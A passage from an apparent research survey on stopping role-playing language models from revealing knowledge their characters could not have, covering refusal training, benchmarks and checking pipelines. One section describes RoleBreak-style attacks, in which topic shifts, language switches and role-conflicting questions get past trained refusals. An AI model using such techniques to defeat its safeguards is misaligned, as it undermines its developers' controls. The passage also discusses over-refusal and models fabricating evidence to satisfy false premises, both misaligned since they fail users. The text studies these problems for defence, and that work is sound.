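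*Character-R1* (2026) rewards the model for analysing the character before it speaks, under labels that include the character's background knowledge. *CRPO* (2026) reports fewer replies from beyond the character's knowledge than with supervised fine-tuning, and warns that standard reinforcement learning tends to make models fabricate plausible facts. The problem includes errors unrelated to the character's era. In one of the paper's examples, Xiaoming, a 20-year-old from Ho Chi Minh City, has said that she gets no holidays, and the user asks why she has no time when her schedule is so flexible. One of the competing models agrees that her business is flexible, contradicting what she said earlier. These results are encouraging for role-play in general but are only indirect evidence about historical knowledge.

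Research on ordinary question answering suggests that models need to be rewarded for declining. *KnowRL* (2025) changed the reward for refusing from positive to −1 while training a 7-billion-parameter model. The model refused more at first, since wrong answers were also penalized. Later its refusals dropped sharply and its wrong answers increased, because a guess had some chance of being rewarded.

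Too much reward for declining causes a model to decline too often. If most of the training questions are unanswerable, a model can earn a high average score by always declining, without learning anything about the character. *KARL* (2026) calls a similar problem the "abstention trap" and avoids it by training in two stages. The model first explores what it knows, then learns to replace wrong answers with refusals.

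A developer can't use *KARL*'s reward unchanged for role-play, however. The reward estimates what the model knows from how many of its own attempts at a question are correct. A model playing Beethoven might write a working quicksort every time, and the reward would then encourage it to answer. As Han and colleagues point out, the relevant limit in role-play is the character's knowledge, not the model's. The reward therefore has to be based on something like the knowledge card, so training will also reinforce any mistakes on the card.

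### Designing the refusal data

No clear evidence shows how many refusals a training set needs. Shao and colleagues used fewer than 100 protective scenes per character, but each scene contains several puzzled replies, and the model saw them up to ten times. They did not compare different numbers of scenes. A developer could train versions with, for example, 0, 25, 100 and 400 scenes and measure leaks and over-refusals in each. The best number probably depends on how varied the scenes are, because a hundred questions about computers may teach the model little more than ten would.

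More training can also damage the model's other abilities. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model whose score on adversarial safety questions rose from 42.49 to 73.51 after fine-tuning on role-play data. But the fine-tuned models became markedly worse at general agent tasks, and the quality of their language declined. Safety refusals differ from in-character ones, but training models to play historical characters could easily cause the same loss. It would matter more for a model that also has to run a game than for one that only talks.

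Who writes the refusals also seems to matter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares preference training on safety refusals written by people with training on refusals the model wrote itself when prompted. The human-written refusals were unlike anything the model would normally write, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other skills. Training on the model's own refusals avoided both problems. For a historical character, a developer could put the knowledge card in the prompt, have the model write the refusals, and then train it on them without the card, much as in DITTO. Someone would still have to remove replies that reveal later knowledge or sound like an assistant.

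The character's wording should vary from one example to the next. *RoleMRC* uses a range of refusal scripts, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a stock phrase. Character-LLM's Beethoven shows the risk of generic wording when he asks, "Could you please explain in detail?" His reply reveals no knowledge he shouldn't have, but any chatbot could have written it. The examples should show Darwin both curious about Mendel's peas and baffled by the double helix.

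The topics of the questions and the people asking them should vary too. If only strangers ask unanswerable questions, the model may learn to make the character suspicious of strangers. *ERABAL* (2024) mixes ordinary and boundary questions in the same dialogue and uses a planning step to decide which kind comes next. This also gives the model practice at returning to normal conversation after a refusal, which it can't get from a protective scene in which every question is beyond the character's knowledge.

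Answerable questions that look like unanswerable ones are probably the most valuable addition. If the training set for Beethoven includes many questions about aeroplanes, the model might learn to express confusion at any mention of flight. But people first flew in a balloon in 1783, when Beethoven was twelve, so he should be able to answer a question about whether people can fly. Similarly, a question about a drum machine could be paired with one about the metronome, which he used. With such pairs, the model can't do well by responding to the topic alone and has to learn something about what Beethoven knew.

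*Staying In Character* offers a way to write these pairs for fictional characters. It takes its benchmark questions from particular scenes in a novel and checks them against the text. For a historical figure, letters and diaries could serve the same purpose. Some pairs, and preferably some whole subjects, should stay out of the training set for testing. If a model playing Beethoven has trained on questions about aeroplanes and balloons, a question about submarines will show more about what it has learned than another one about aeroplanes.

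## Indirect and anachronistic questions that get past the refusal

A model that plays Beethoven and has learned to express puzzlement at aeroplanes may still explain how a submarine works. Users ask questions in ways the developer didn't anticipate. They change the subject or the language, ask for an opinion instead of a fact, or mention something modern while asking about something else. In *RoleBreak*, Tang and colleagues collected questions that exploit these gaps. They describe character hallucination as a kind of jailbreak, which in safety research means getting a model to do what it was trained to refuse. They trace the failures to two causes, query sparsity and role-query conflict.

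### Subjects and languages the training left out

Query sparsity means that the training questions cover only a small part of what users can ask. Tang and colleagues' main example is a Beethoven model trained on protective scenes. It declined when a user asked how to write a quick sort in Python, but when a user asked about plate tectonics, a theory from the 1960s, it replied "Certainly!" and explained it. Both topics postdate Beethoven, so Tang and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to refuse questions about computing but not about geology. This is plausible, since the training loss doesn't refer to dates.

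Even Beethoven's refusal revealed a little knowledge from after his era. He said that his expertise did not lie "in the realm of computing", although the question had not mentioned computing. Tang and colleagues count this reply as a success.

The model also failed when the Python question was in Chinese, replying "Sure!" and writing the code. Tang and colleagues point out that the refusal training contained no Chinese, which may well be the reason. But the English version asks how one writes a quick sort, while the Chinese version asks the model to write one. A request for code is closer to an assistant's usual work, so it might have got past the refusal in English too. Testing both wordings in both languages would separate the two effects.

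Sparse training also causes failures on questions the character should answer. Tang and colleagues count Beethoven's reply about his "Immortal Beloved" letter as one such failure, because neither the role-play training nor the character's description covered it. The model instead used what biographers have written about the letter.

Adding protective scenes for every missing subject would require a lot of training data. Tang and colleagues list 20 subjects, from household chores to medicine. Fifteen scenes on each, in ten languages, would come to 3,000 scenes per character, more than Shao and colleagues used for any character's entire life. A developer might not need them all, since a model that has learned to refuse questions about physics may also refuse some about chemistry.

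### Questions that pull against the role

Role-query conflict arises when the instruction to play the character and the user's question call for different replies. Tang and colleagues asked a model playing Beethoven what he thought of electronic music and its influence on classical composition. The model replied that electronic music introduces innovative sounds and textures that can greatly enhance classical works. This reply states hardly any facts, but it still leaks modern knowledge because Beethoven could not have heard electronic music.

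This question is harder to refuse than the one about Python. Beethoven should have strong opinions about music, so a model that gives one seems to be playing the part well. Only the word "electronic" shows that the question falls outside his era, since a Viennese critic of his time could have written the rest.

To produce many conflicts, Tang and colleagues matched characters with similar descriptions and mixed up their roles and questions. This is probably how the Hongwu Emperor was given a question about the Organisation of African Unity in 1963. The organisation's first chairman was another emperor, Haile Selassie of Ethiopia. The similarity makes the mismatch harder to notice, because one emperor can give a sensible answer to most questions meant for another. DITTO also uses mismatched questions, but to train refusals.

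### How often the questions succeed

The full test has 1,013 questions for 50 characters. GPT-4 wrote questions on subjects outside each character's expertise, translated ordinary questions into Chinese, and picked out easily overlooked details of the character's life. Tang and colleagues also replaced the characters' names, so that a model would not do better merely because a character appeared in its training data. The Hongwu Emperor became "3ff", but his description still called him the founding emperor of the Ming dynasty, so the new name probably did little to hide his identity.

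GPT-4 judged whether each reply contained a character hallucination. Llama-3-8b hallucinated in 59% of its replies with only a prompt, 54% with protective training and 44% with DITTO. RoleFact, which weighs the model's stored knowledge against retrieved text, had the lowest rate, at 40%. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) developed it for fictional characters in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*.

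Tang and colleagues also tested Character-LLM training without the protective scenes, and the resulting model hallucinated in 57% of its replies. The scenes therefore seem to have made a difference of only three percentage points, which could be chance in a test of this size. This disappointing result is the closest thing to a large-scale measurement of what protective scenes achieve. However, it is a deliberately hard test for the scenes, because its questions were chosen to fall outside the training.

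The judge looked for any inconsistency with the character's facts, personality, values or background, and many of the questions were ones the character should have answered, so these percentages are not leak rates. A wrong detail about Beethoven's childhood would count as much as an explanation of plate tectonics. Tang and colleagues report one overall rate for each model, so their results don't show whether changing the subject, the language or the role works best.

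The models are also old. GPT-3.5 hallucinated in 48% of its replies and Claude 3 Haiku in 41%. Newer models would probably do better on questions like the one about plate tectonics, since GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-4o on modern concepts in Han and colleagues' CHARM benchmark.

### Narrator Mode

Narrator Mode, Tang and colleagues' alternative to refusing, has three steps:

1. The model writes a global outline of the character's background, personality, emotional range and ways of dealing with other people.
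2. For each question, it writes a local plot that describes the setting, the character's actions and feelings, and some background that justifies the coming reply.
3. After replying, it checks the reply against the outline, the plot and the user's question, and rewrites it if necessary.

The method requires no further training, so it also works with commercial models. This table compares it with a plain prompt and with RoleFact. The coherence scores, from 1 to 5, are GPT-4's ratings of whether the character, question and reply form a coherent story.

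| Method | Llama-3-8b, hallucinations | Llama-3-8b, coherence | GPT-3.5, hallucinations | GPT-3.5, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 59% | 3.45 | 48% | 4.13 |
| RoleFact | 40% | 3.14 | 37% | 3.36 |
| Narrator Mode | 41% | 3.78 | 36% | 4.21 |

Narrator Mode and RoleFact score almost the same on hallucinations, so the case for Narrator Mode rests on coherence. GPT-4 rated coherence under instructions that when a question conflicts with the role, the reply "should not simply refuse to answer", and "I can't" was an example of what to mark down. RoleFact therefore lost points for refusing, while Narrator Mode's prompt already forbade the same phrases. The scores confirm that Narrator Mode refuses less, but they are poor evidence that readers would prefer its stories.

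Tang and colleagues also measured whether a judge could pick, from four options, the question a reply was answering. They report that refusal-based methods caused a marked decline, but on Llama-3-8b the score fell only from 0.77 to between 0.73 and 0.76. Good refusals should also lower the score somewhat, because a character who doesn't understand a question will repeat less of it.

In a longer conversation with the Hongwu Emperor in Narrator Mode, the narration describes him as ignorant of things from after his time, but his spoken replies show knowledge of them. When the user asks about an organisation for African unity, the narration transports him to a modern setting and says that the organisation is unfamiliar to him. He then replies that it was founded long after his reign. The next question, in Chinese, asks how his studies at the Royal Academy of Dramatic Art influenced his Shakespearean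 roles. The narration describes him as perplexed, but he concedes that he may not have performed in Shakespeare's plays, as if he knew them, although Shakespeare was born 166 years after he died.

The narration correctly describes the emperor's ignorance both times, so the model evidently detected the problem. The final check misses the contradiction because it does not cover what the emperor could know. A developer could add the knowledge card to that check, although the instruction to avoid refusals would still encourage the model to answer.

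Tang and colleagues acknowledge a different failure, in which the model invents too much. In their example, Narrator Mode's Herbert Simon calls the discovery of the muon neutrino an important milestone, then compares the way new particles reshape physics with the way new insights reshape the study of behaviour. They consider this out of character. One reply they count as a success isn't much better. When a user asks the actress Zhang Ziyi for a piece of PHP code, she says she isn't familiar with programming and suggests tackling the problem like a film role, which gives the user no code and hardly advances the story.

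Narrator Mode may suit a fan who wants to write about Beethoven and Mozart composing together. It's a poor choice for a character who must stay ignorant of the future, because it has the model find a way to answer every question.

### Anachronisms inside a premise

A question about a character's own life can still contain something the character could not know. RoleKE-Bench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that includes the question to Martin Luther King Jr. about the creator of Python, has 495 such questions. To make them, GPT-4o was used to write short, true, first-person statements from the Wikipedia articles on nine characters. One of Newton's was that he took his BA at Cambridge in August 1665. GPT-4o then changed one detail to something beyond the character's knowledge, using a list of 361 academic fields for ideas. Newton's statement became a question about whether he had taken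 his degree at Tsinghua, a university in Beijing that opened in 1911.

Another 495 questions contain the same statements, each with an error the character should be able to correct, such as dating Newton's degree to 1663. This gives 990 questions, 110 for each character.

Newton could truthfully reply that he took his degree at Cambridge, but he should be asking what Tsinghua is. King likewise flatly denies that van Rossum was his father when he should be asking who van Rossum is. The model checks whether the claim is true before checking whether the character could understand it. Because the claim is false, the model can easily correct it, and the correction sounds like good role-play.

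The anachronism is also easy to miss. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* explains that recognising one means retrieving and comparing overlapping periods, such as a president's lifetime and the years in which a technology was available. King's and van Rossum's lifetimes overlap, so comparing them does not reveal the anachronism. The model has to compare King's dates with those of the programming language, which the question mentions only to identify van Rossum.

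None of the 21 models handled more than 65% of the anachronisms correctly. The table gives results for five of the models, first by the subject of the anachronistic question, then for all anachronisms and all correctable false claims.

| Model | Events | Relationships | Identity | Attitudes | All anachronisms | All false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.6% | 29.2% | 26.6% | 11.0% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
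| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 69.1% | 56.5% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.8% | 74.4% | 61.1% | 31.2% | 54.0% | 46.6% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 55.2% | 70.8% | 63.8% | 55.2% | 58.2% | 27.0% |
| LLaMA3-70b | 65.2% | 77.4% | 68.6% | 50.5% | 65.0% | 32.7% |

The two overall figures for DeepSeek-R1 are recalculated from its scores on the four kinds of question, because the published averages for the reasoning models are wrong. DeepSeek-R1's published average on false claims, 60.35%, is higher than any of the four scores it averages.

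These results make the models look worse at keeping secrets than they are, because RoleKE-Bench counts a plain denial as a failure even when it reveals nothing that wasn't in the question. It also counts Newton's remarks on Marie Curie's work as a failure, and those do reveal something new. The difference may not matter in a museum exhibit, where either reply spoils the illusion, but it matters in a mystery game, where such a denial gives nothing away.

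Models built for role-play had no clear advantage. CharacterGLM handled 28.8% of the anachronisms and Xingchen-Plus 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for style and personality can weaken a model's knowledge.

Nineteen of the 21 models did worst on anachronisms in questions about the character's attitudes, meaning feelings and opinions. This is the most useful result for someone writing test questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model concentrates on stating an opinion and overlooks the anachronism, which also seems to have happened when the model playing Beethoven praised electronic music. All the models answered the same 70 attitude questions, so those questions might be unusually hard for some other reason. Still, the two tests had similar results, and a developer who only checks factual questions could miss a serious weakness.

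### False claims about the character's own life

Most models did worse on correctable false claims than on anachronisms, by margins that ranged from 32 percentage points for LLaMA3-70b to 8 for GPT-4o and less than 2 for GPT-3.5. False claims about attitudes were among the easier ones to correct. GPT-4o corrected 51.4% of them but only 39.3% of those about events. A false opinion can openly contradict what a character is known for, but a false claim about an event may only change a date, and a degree in 1663 sounds as likely as one in 1665.

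To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues plotted LLaMA3-8b's activations for true, false and anachronistic questions on a two-dimensional map. The true and false questions overlapped heavily, while the anachronistic ones lay further away. They conclude that the model fails to detect false claims because it represents them much like true ones.

That's a reasonable account of the false claims, but the map is weaker evidence of whether the model recognises an anachronism. A question to Socrates about cloud computing contains words unusual in questions to him, so it would probably stand apart on the map even if the model took no account of dates.

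Zhang and colleagues tested two simple aids on three models, and the results show more clearly how the problems differ. They gave the models either passages retrieved from the character's Wikipedia article or four example questions with good replies. The table shows how often the models then responded correctly.

| Model | False claims, plain | With passages | With examples | Anachronisms, plain | With passages | With examples |
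|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8% | 47.1% | 26.3% | 25.3% | 28.5% | 61.4% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 27.0% | 49.5% | 28.1% | 58.2% | 66.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2-7b | 14.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 41.0% | 62.0% |

The passages helped far more with false claims and the examples far more with anachronisms. To correct a claim about who taught Beethoven the violin, a model needs the teacher's name. To respond well to a question about Python, it needs guidance that King should sound puzzled, which an article about King doesn't contain. With retrieved passages, LLaMA3-8b's King still said "I must correct you" and denied being van Rossum's son. If anything, a biography makes this mistake more likely because it supplies the correction. Zhang and colleagues' remedy combines passages and examples with a step in which the model doubts the question.

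The improvement from examples may be partly illusory, though, because every question in RoleKE-Bench contains an error and the test does not penalize a model for doubting all questions. A model playing King could say "I am not familiar with this" about his own church without lowering its score. The true statements that GPT-4o started from would make good control questions. For example, a developer could ask the model playing Newton whether he took his degree at Cambridge in 1665 and count how often it denies this.

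Asking several anachronistic questions in a row can make a model better or worse at detecting them. Zhang and colleagues put up to three similar questions about the same character before the one they graded. Qwen2-7b's success on anachronisms rose from 30.2% with no earlier questions to 44.9% with three. LLaMA3-8b's fell from 58.2% to 48.7% after one earlier question and recovered only to 53.9% after three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier questions improve detection, but LLaMA3-8b without their remedy did worse with them.

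### Questions that take the knowledge for granted

CHARM's two questions about smartphones show how wording can make a question harder to decline. Asking Shakespeare whether he knows what a smartphone is draws attention to the limits of his knowledge. Asking what he does when his smartphone's battery dies assumes he already knows, so the model has to question the user's assumption.

Ordinary assistants have similar trouble with false assumptions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions, with five levels of how strongly the question assumed the claim was true. The mildest asked neutrally whether the claim was true, and the strongest demanded a piece of writing that supported it with evidence. The more strongly a question assumed a false claim,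 the more often the models went along with it.

Reasoning before replying helped only a little. With reasoning, models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims across all five strengths, and 37% to 70% for the strongest demands. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 of the failures from two open models and found that the model had made up evidence in about 12% of them, almost always because the user had asked for an article or report. The researchers suggest that models take a firmly worded assumption as a sign that the user wants agreement.

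No one in this experiment was playing a character, but it suggests a way to make questions for Darwin progressively harder:

- Have you heard of the double helix?
- How did the double helix change your view of inheritance?
- Write to Hooker and explain how the double helix supports your theory.

The letter to Hooker is probably the hardest to refuse. Darwin often wrote to Hooker, so the task suits him, and the user has asked for a piece of writing instead of an answer. Fact-checking would catch a false health claim, but it wouldn't catch this request, because the structure of DNA does support evolution. The only problem is that Darwin couldn't have known about it.

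Some questions need knowledge from beyond the boundary without mentioning it, like the one about the Tokyo Olympics in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, where a date reveals that knowledge. In role-play, a decision can also reveal it.

Zhang tested this with game characters whose prompts contained secrets the characters could not perceive. When a companion asked what had been said, eleven open models used the secret 82 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The difference was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught the words, and 50 points when the question was what to do next. Four of the models also had to choose one of two places to search, and they chose a place 49 to 63 points more often when the secret pointed to it than when the secret pointed to the other.

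Those secrets were in the prompt, so the results may not carry over to knowledge from training. If they do, a model playing a historical figure could reveal knowledge of the future without saying anything anachronistic. For example, on the morning of Waterloo, Napoleon did not expect the Prussians to arrive that day. If a user asks a simulated Napoleon for his orders and he sends a strong force to guard his right flank, the order could reflect knowledge that they were coming. To detect this, a tester would have to compare the order with what Napoleon believed that morning.

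## Checking a question's date and premises before answering

A model that plays a character has to decide whether the character could know the answer to a question, then reply in the character's voice. Models often reply in character without properly checking what the character could know. For example, GPT-4o declined far more of Han and colleagues' questions about modern people once it had written that its character did not know those people. A developer can enforce this order by sending one request to a model to judge the question and another to answer it in character.

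### Dating the scene and checking who was there

Ahn and colleagues tried this on TimeChara, their test with characters from novels. Of its 10,895 questions, 2,923 are about events in the character's future, 3,459 about past events the character witnessed, and 1,886 about past events where the character was absent. The other 2,627 test general knowledge of the past, for example by asking Harry Potter in his second year who Dobby is. Nearly half of those 2,627 rest on a false premise.

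Their method, Narrative-Experts, uses the same model for up to three calls:

1. The first call dates the event. The model, which isn't playing anyone yet, recalls the scene behind the question and names its book and chapter. A program compares this with the character's position in the story. If the scene comes later, the program skips the second call and writes a hint that the question concerns the character's future, so the character should not answer it.
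2. The second call checks presence. The model lists everyone in the scene, including people the question leaves out, and looks for the character on the list. If the character was absent, the hint warns against implying that it was there.
3. The third call plays the character, with the question and any hint in its prompt.

A user might ask Harry, at Christmas in his first year, how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school. That Christmas falls in chapter 12 of the first book and the car journey in chapter 5 of the second, so the program adds the hint about the future. The model only has to find the scene, without also working out the order of events while playing Harry. This probably helps, since playing a role made most of Bai and colleagues' models less accurate.

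The table shows how often two models replied correctly on a sample of 600 questions. The plain prompt already included the character's place in the story and an instruction not to mention anything after that point.

| Questions about | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4o, with checks | GPT-4 Turbo, plain prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future | 46.0% | 94.5% | 46.5% | 92.5% |
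| Past events the character missed | 74.0% | 84.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Past events the character witnessed | 90.0% | 83.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| General knowledge of the past | 65.5% | 68.5% | 59.0% | 67.5% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 82.2% | 62.7% | 83.3% |

The improvement on questions about the future is large, and simpler techniques fell far short of it. GPT-4 Turbo reached 48.5% when told to think step by step, 47.0% with four worked examples, and 48.0% when it could criticise and revise its own reply up to three times.

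The checks are most useful when a question is about events soon after the character's point in time. Ahn and colleagues asked models playing Harry or Hermione 15 questions about events late in the last Harry Potter book, setting the character at the start of each school year in turn. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo handled all 15 correctly when the character was at least four years before the events, but only seven at the start of the same school year.

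The checks make replies slower and more expensive. A plain prompt needs one model call, while the checks need two for a question judged to be about the character's future and three for any other. They also cause over-refusal. GPT-4o's success on questions about events the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the checks. There were only 100 such questions, so some of the fall could be chance, and GPT-4 Turbo's success rate did not fall.

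Even a fairly accurate check will make mistakes in a long conversation. GPT-4 Turbo's date check correctly placed 94.5% of past events in the past. If its errors are independent, a user who asks 20 questions about the character's past has about a 68% chance (1 − 0.945^20) of getting at least one false alarm.

A model can still reply incorrectly after receiving a correct hint. In a version of the method that could also look up passages from the novels, GPT-3.5's date check recognised the future event in 89.5% of the questions about future events. But GPT-3.5 handled only 46.0% of those questions correctly when it played the character, so it must have failed to follow nearly half of the correct hints. Developers should measure the checks and the final replies separately, because a better dating prompt won't help if the checks are right and the replies are wrong.

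### Why looking things up can cause leaks

Ahn and colleagues also tested retrieval without the checks. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo up to six paragraphs from the novels for each question, its success on questions about the future fell from 46.5% to 33.5%. A search based on a question about Harry's wife will find passages about his marriage, so the spoiler is then in the model's prompt as well as its weights.

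*Staying In Character* reports the same effect in a newer model, GPT-5-mini. The model refused 38.2% of the questions it should have refused when given only a character profile, but only 10.0% when it used ordinary retrieval from the whole novel.

Discarding every retrieved passage from after the character's position in the story brought GPT-4 Turbo's success on questions about the future to 50.0%, only 3.5 points above the plain prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. The cutoff removes later events from the prompt but not from what the model learned in training. Retrieval did help with general knowledge of the past, where success rose from 59.0% to 72.0%.

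Ahn and colleagues got their best results by combining the two methods. The checking calls receive all the retrieved passages, including those from the character's future, so they can detect spoilers. The role-playing call receives only the earlier passages, or none if the date check places the question in the future, which keeps spoilers out of its input. GPT-4o's overall success rose from 82.2% with the checks alone to 87.5%, and its success on witnessed events recovered slightly, to 86%.

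### Recalling related facts and doubting the question

Dating an event doesn't help much when the question has a false premise, such as that Martin Luther King Jr.'s father created Python. Zhang and colleagues designed Self-Recollection and Self-Doubt for such questions. The model first restates who the character is. It then recalls three things indirectly related to the question, without answering it, and a program uses each of these to search the character's Wikipedia article. Next, the model looks for reasons to challenge the question. In a final call, it writes the reply using all of this and a few example replies.

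Searching with recollections instead of the question makes a false claim in the question less likely to affect the search results. Given the false claim about Karl Amenda's violin lessons, LLaMA3-8b, playing Beethoven with ordinary retrieval, credited another violinist, Ignaz Schuppanzigh, with Beethoven's early training. With the full method, it correctly named Franz Rovantini, and then a later teacher, Franz Anton Ries.

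The table shows how often three models responded well to questions containing something beyond the character's knowledge.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA3-8b | Qwen2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 25.3% | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| "Think step by step" | 22.6% | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| Reviewing its own reply | 26.3% | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| Four worked examples | 61.4% | 79.0% | 62.0% |
| Examples and retrieved passages | 82.2% | 88.9% | 76.4% |
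| Self-Recollection and Self-Doubt | 85.9% | 91.3% | 81.4% |

The full method did best, but four worked examples achieved about 60% of its gain for each model without any extra calls. Examples and passages together came within about five points of the full method, so recollection and doubt add little on anachronisms. They help more with false claims about the character's own life, where the full method succeeded 63% to 74% of the time, compared with 34% to 64% for examples and passages. A developer who mainly wants to prevent anachronisms, such as Beethoven discussing Python, should probably start with the examples.

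The doubt step could also make a model challenge sound questions, which this test doesn't penalise.

Telling a model to think step by step barely helped, and it made two of the three models slightly worse. This is probably because the instruction doesn't specify what to think about, so the model may reason only about whether van Rossum was King's father. The checking calls in Narrative-Experts also tell the model to reason step by step, but they seem to help more because each covers one narrow matter, such as which chapter a scene comes from.

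### Checking the draft as well as the question

Checking a question's date won't catch every leak of future knowledge, because a model can reveal later events without being asked about them. Sadeq and colleagues give an example from *How to Train Your Dragon*, set after the hero Hiccup's first day of dragon training. The trainees are grumbling about having to read a dragon manual, and a model playing one of them, Ruffnut, says they don't need it because they have "our own fearless leader, Hiccup". At that point in the story, Hiccup has done nothing to earn that description.

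Sadeq and colleagues' method, RoleFact, checks the reply before the user sees it. The model drafts a reply from a character profile and retrieved scenes, then splits the draft into separate factual claims. Any claim that the retrieved scenes support can stay. For each of the others, the model judges m times whether the story supports the claim. If it says yes k times, the claim stays when

k / m ≥ t

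where t is a threshold that Sadeq and colleagues set at 0.6. The model then rewrites the reply without the claims that failed.

Raising the threshold keeps out more of what the model remembers, including events from the character's future, which makes replies safer but less informative. Sadeq and colleagues also tried keeping only claims that the retrieved text supported. On questions that mix up different stories, this cut GPT-3.5's output from 3.8 supported facts per reply to 2.8. RoleFact kept 3.7, and a larger share of its claims were correct (72%, compared with 65% for the strict version and 61% with no checking).

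RoleFact reduced the number of facts from a character's future in models' replies, but many remained. On questions about particular scenes, the number fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies for GPT-3.5 and from 29.6 to 17.1 for Llama-3-8b.

The wording of the memory check may explain why so many remained. The model has to judge whether the storyline supports the claim, but the wording doesn't specify how far the story has got. A true statement about Harry's last year at school could therefore pass when he is still in his first, and a model that remembers the books well would be more confident in it. For a historical figure, a developer should instead ask something like "Could Darwin have known this in March 1882?"

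Checking every claim also takes many calls. A draft with five claims needs at least eight: one to write it, one to split it into claims, five to compare the claims with the retrieved text and one to rewrite the draft. The repeated judgements add more calls.

### Giving the character a limited memory

Much of this work can happen before the conversation starts. *Staying In Character* describes ReverieMem, a system in which a model reads a novel scene by scene and builds a memory for each main character. The model writes a first-person summary of every scene the character was in, without using later parts of the book. It also stores separate facts, each with a list of the characters who could know it.

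A character is listed as able to know a fact if they took part in the event, observed it, belong to an organisation in which the fact is public, or live in a world where everyone knows it. Inspector Lestrade, for instance, was not at Baker Street when Sherlock Holmes worked out a messenger's background, so he should not confirm that Holmes was right. During a conversation, the system searches only the facts the character could know. If those facts don't support an answer, the system prompts the model to say so in the character's voice.

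With this memory, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 68.1% of the questions it should have answered and refused 81.2% of those it should have refused. When the researchers kept the same facts but let every character use all of them, the rates fell to 55.0% and 49.8%. When they shuffled the lists at random, the model correctly answered only 30.5% of the questions it should have answered but still refused 77.2% of the others, which shows that withholding facts at random is enough to make a model refuse.

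However, the comparison with other systems favours ReverieMem, because the test marks answers using the same judgements about who could know each fact that ReverieMem relies on. The 81.2% shows how well the model keeps to those judgements more than whether they are right, although the researchers checked them against the novels and discarded doubtful cases. The system uses only 7.4% more text and takes only 11.6% longer per reply than a single-pass version, but someone has to build and check the memory first.

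Limiting a character's knowledge to a given time does not give it the outlook it had then. *ArcANE* tests this by putting the same situation to a character at different stages of a story. In one example, a former bully asks Harry for help ten years later. Harry should refuse early in the series and accept by the end. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.4 out of 100 when its prompt described how the character had changed up to that chapter, and 57.7 with the best alternative. It scored 52.1 with context modelled on TimeChara, about the same as with only the character's identity and the chapter (52.4).

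The result probably has some bearing on historical figures, since one of the five books in the main test is Benjamin Franklin's autobiography. A model playing Darwin as he sets sail on the *Beagle* in 1831 should not know the theory of natural selection, and it should still expect to become a clergyman. The developer may only need to write a short label for the character's current stage, which worked nearly as well as the full description for two of the three models in a smaller test.

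*ArcANE* orders events by chapter, as TimeChara does, which puts flashbacks in the wrong place. *ACTOR* puts scenes in the order in which they happen. A model proposes moving any scene that seems out of sequence, and a separate check looks for evidence in the text before the scene is moved. In *ACTOR*'s test, the role-playing model picks the character's next action from four options. After training on such data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model chose correctly 86.0% of the time, up from 77.0%. The test measures how well the model predicts behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reordering or show whether the model would decline a question.

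A knowledge boundary should depend on when the character learned of an event, which neither the event's date nor its chapter reliably shows. Near the end of the last Harry Potter book, Harry sees Professor Snape's memories of events from before Harry was born. A system that went by event date would wrongly let Harry know about them in his first year, while one that went by chapter would not. For a flashback to Harry's own childhood, the date would give the right result and the chapter the wrong one. Each memory should therefore include a separate date for when the character learned of the event.

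### One question to Darwin, step by step

Suppose a user asks Darwin, at home in March 1882, "Did reading Mendel's paper change your mind about gemmules?" A developer could combine the methods above as follows:

1. **List the assumptions.** Outside the role, a model lists what the question takes for granted: that Mendel published a paper, that Darwin read it, and that Darwin had a view on gemmules.
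2. **Compare the dates.** Mendel's paper dates from 1866 and Darwin's account of gemmules from 1868. Both come before March 1882, so both pass. A system that checked only dates would stop here and let Darwin discuss the paper.
3. **Check access.** This step replaces the question of who was in the scene. The model looks up Mendel on the knowledge card instead of relying on its memory, which may include the popular story that Darwin owned an uncut copy of the paper. The card says that the work was apparently unknown to him.
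4. **Write the hint.** It says that Darwin does not know of this paper but can discuss gemmules freely. TimeChara's hint, which tells the character not to answer the question, would needlessly rule out the second half.
5. **Retrieve passages.** The system searches Darwin's own books and letters up to March 1882 for what he wrote about gemmules.
6. **Draft the reply.** The role-playing model has Darwin say that he doesn't know the paper and ask where it appeared. It then has him defend his gemmules, which he says would explain why a trait can vanish and return in one plant out of four.
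7. **Check the draft.** Everything passes except the last detail, which is Mendel's result. The model rewrites the reply without it.

The draft in this example is invented, but the slip in step 6 is realistic. The model could still supply Mendel's ratio from its own memory even though the question passed the date check, the hint was correct and the retrieved passages were safe.

Running all seven steps would be slow for a chat. A developer could skip the access check when a question plainly fails the date check, and could check all the claims in a draft with one call. In a mystery game, the full set of checks may justify the delay.

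### What changes when the character really lived

Dating is harder for historical figures because their lives aren't divided into numbered chapters. *AI Historian* (2026) describes a system that places statements from biographies on a timeline. When its developers simply prompted a model to do this, it finished in under two and a half minutes but often put sentences in the wrong period. The model had to work out how much of a passage a date applied to, restore the order when a biographer looked back, and decide whether two biographies described the same event. The full system recovered the dates perfectly in the simpler kinds of task, so the problem looks manageable, but the evaluation had only six cases.

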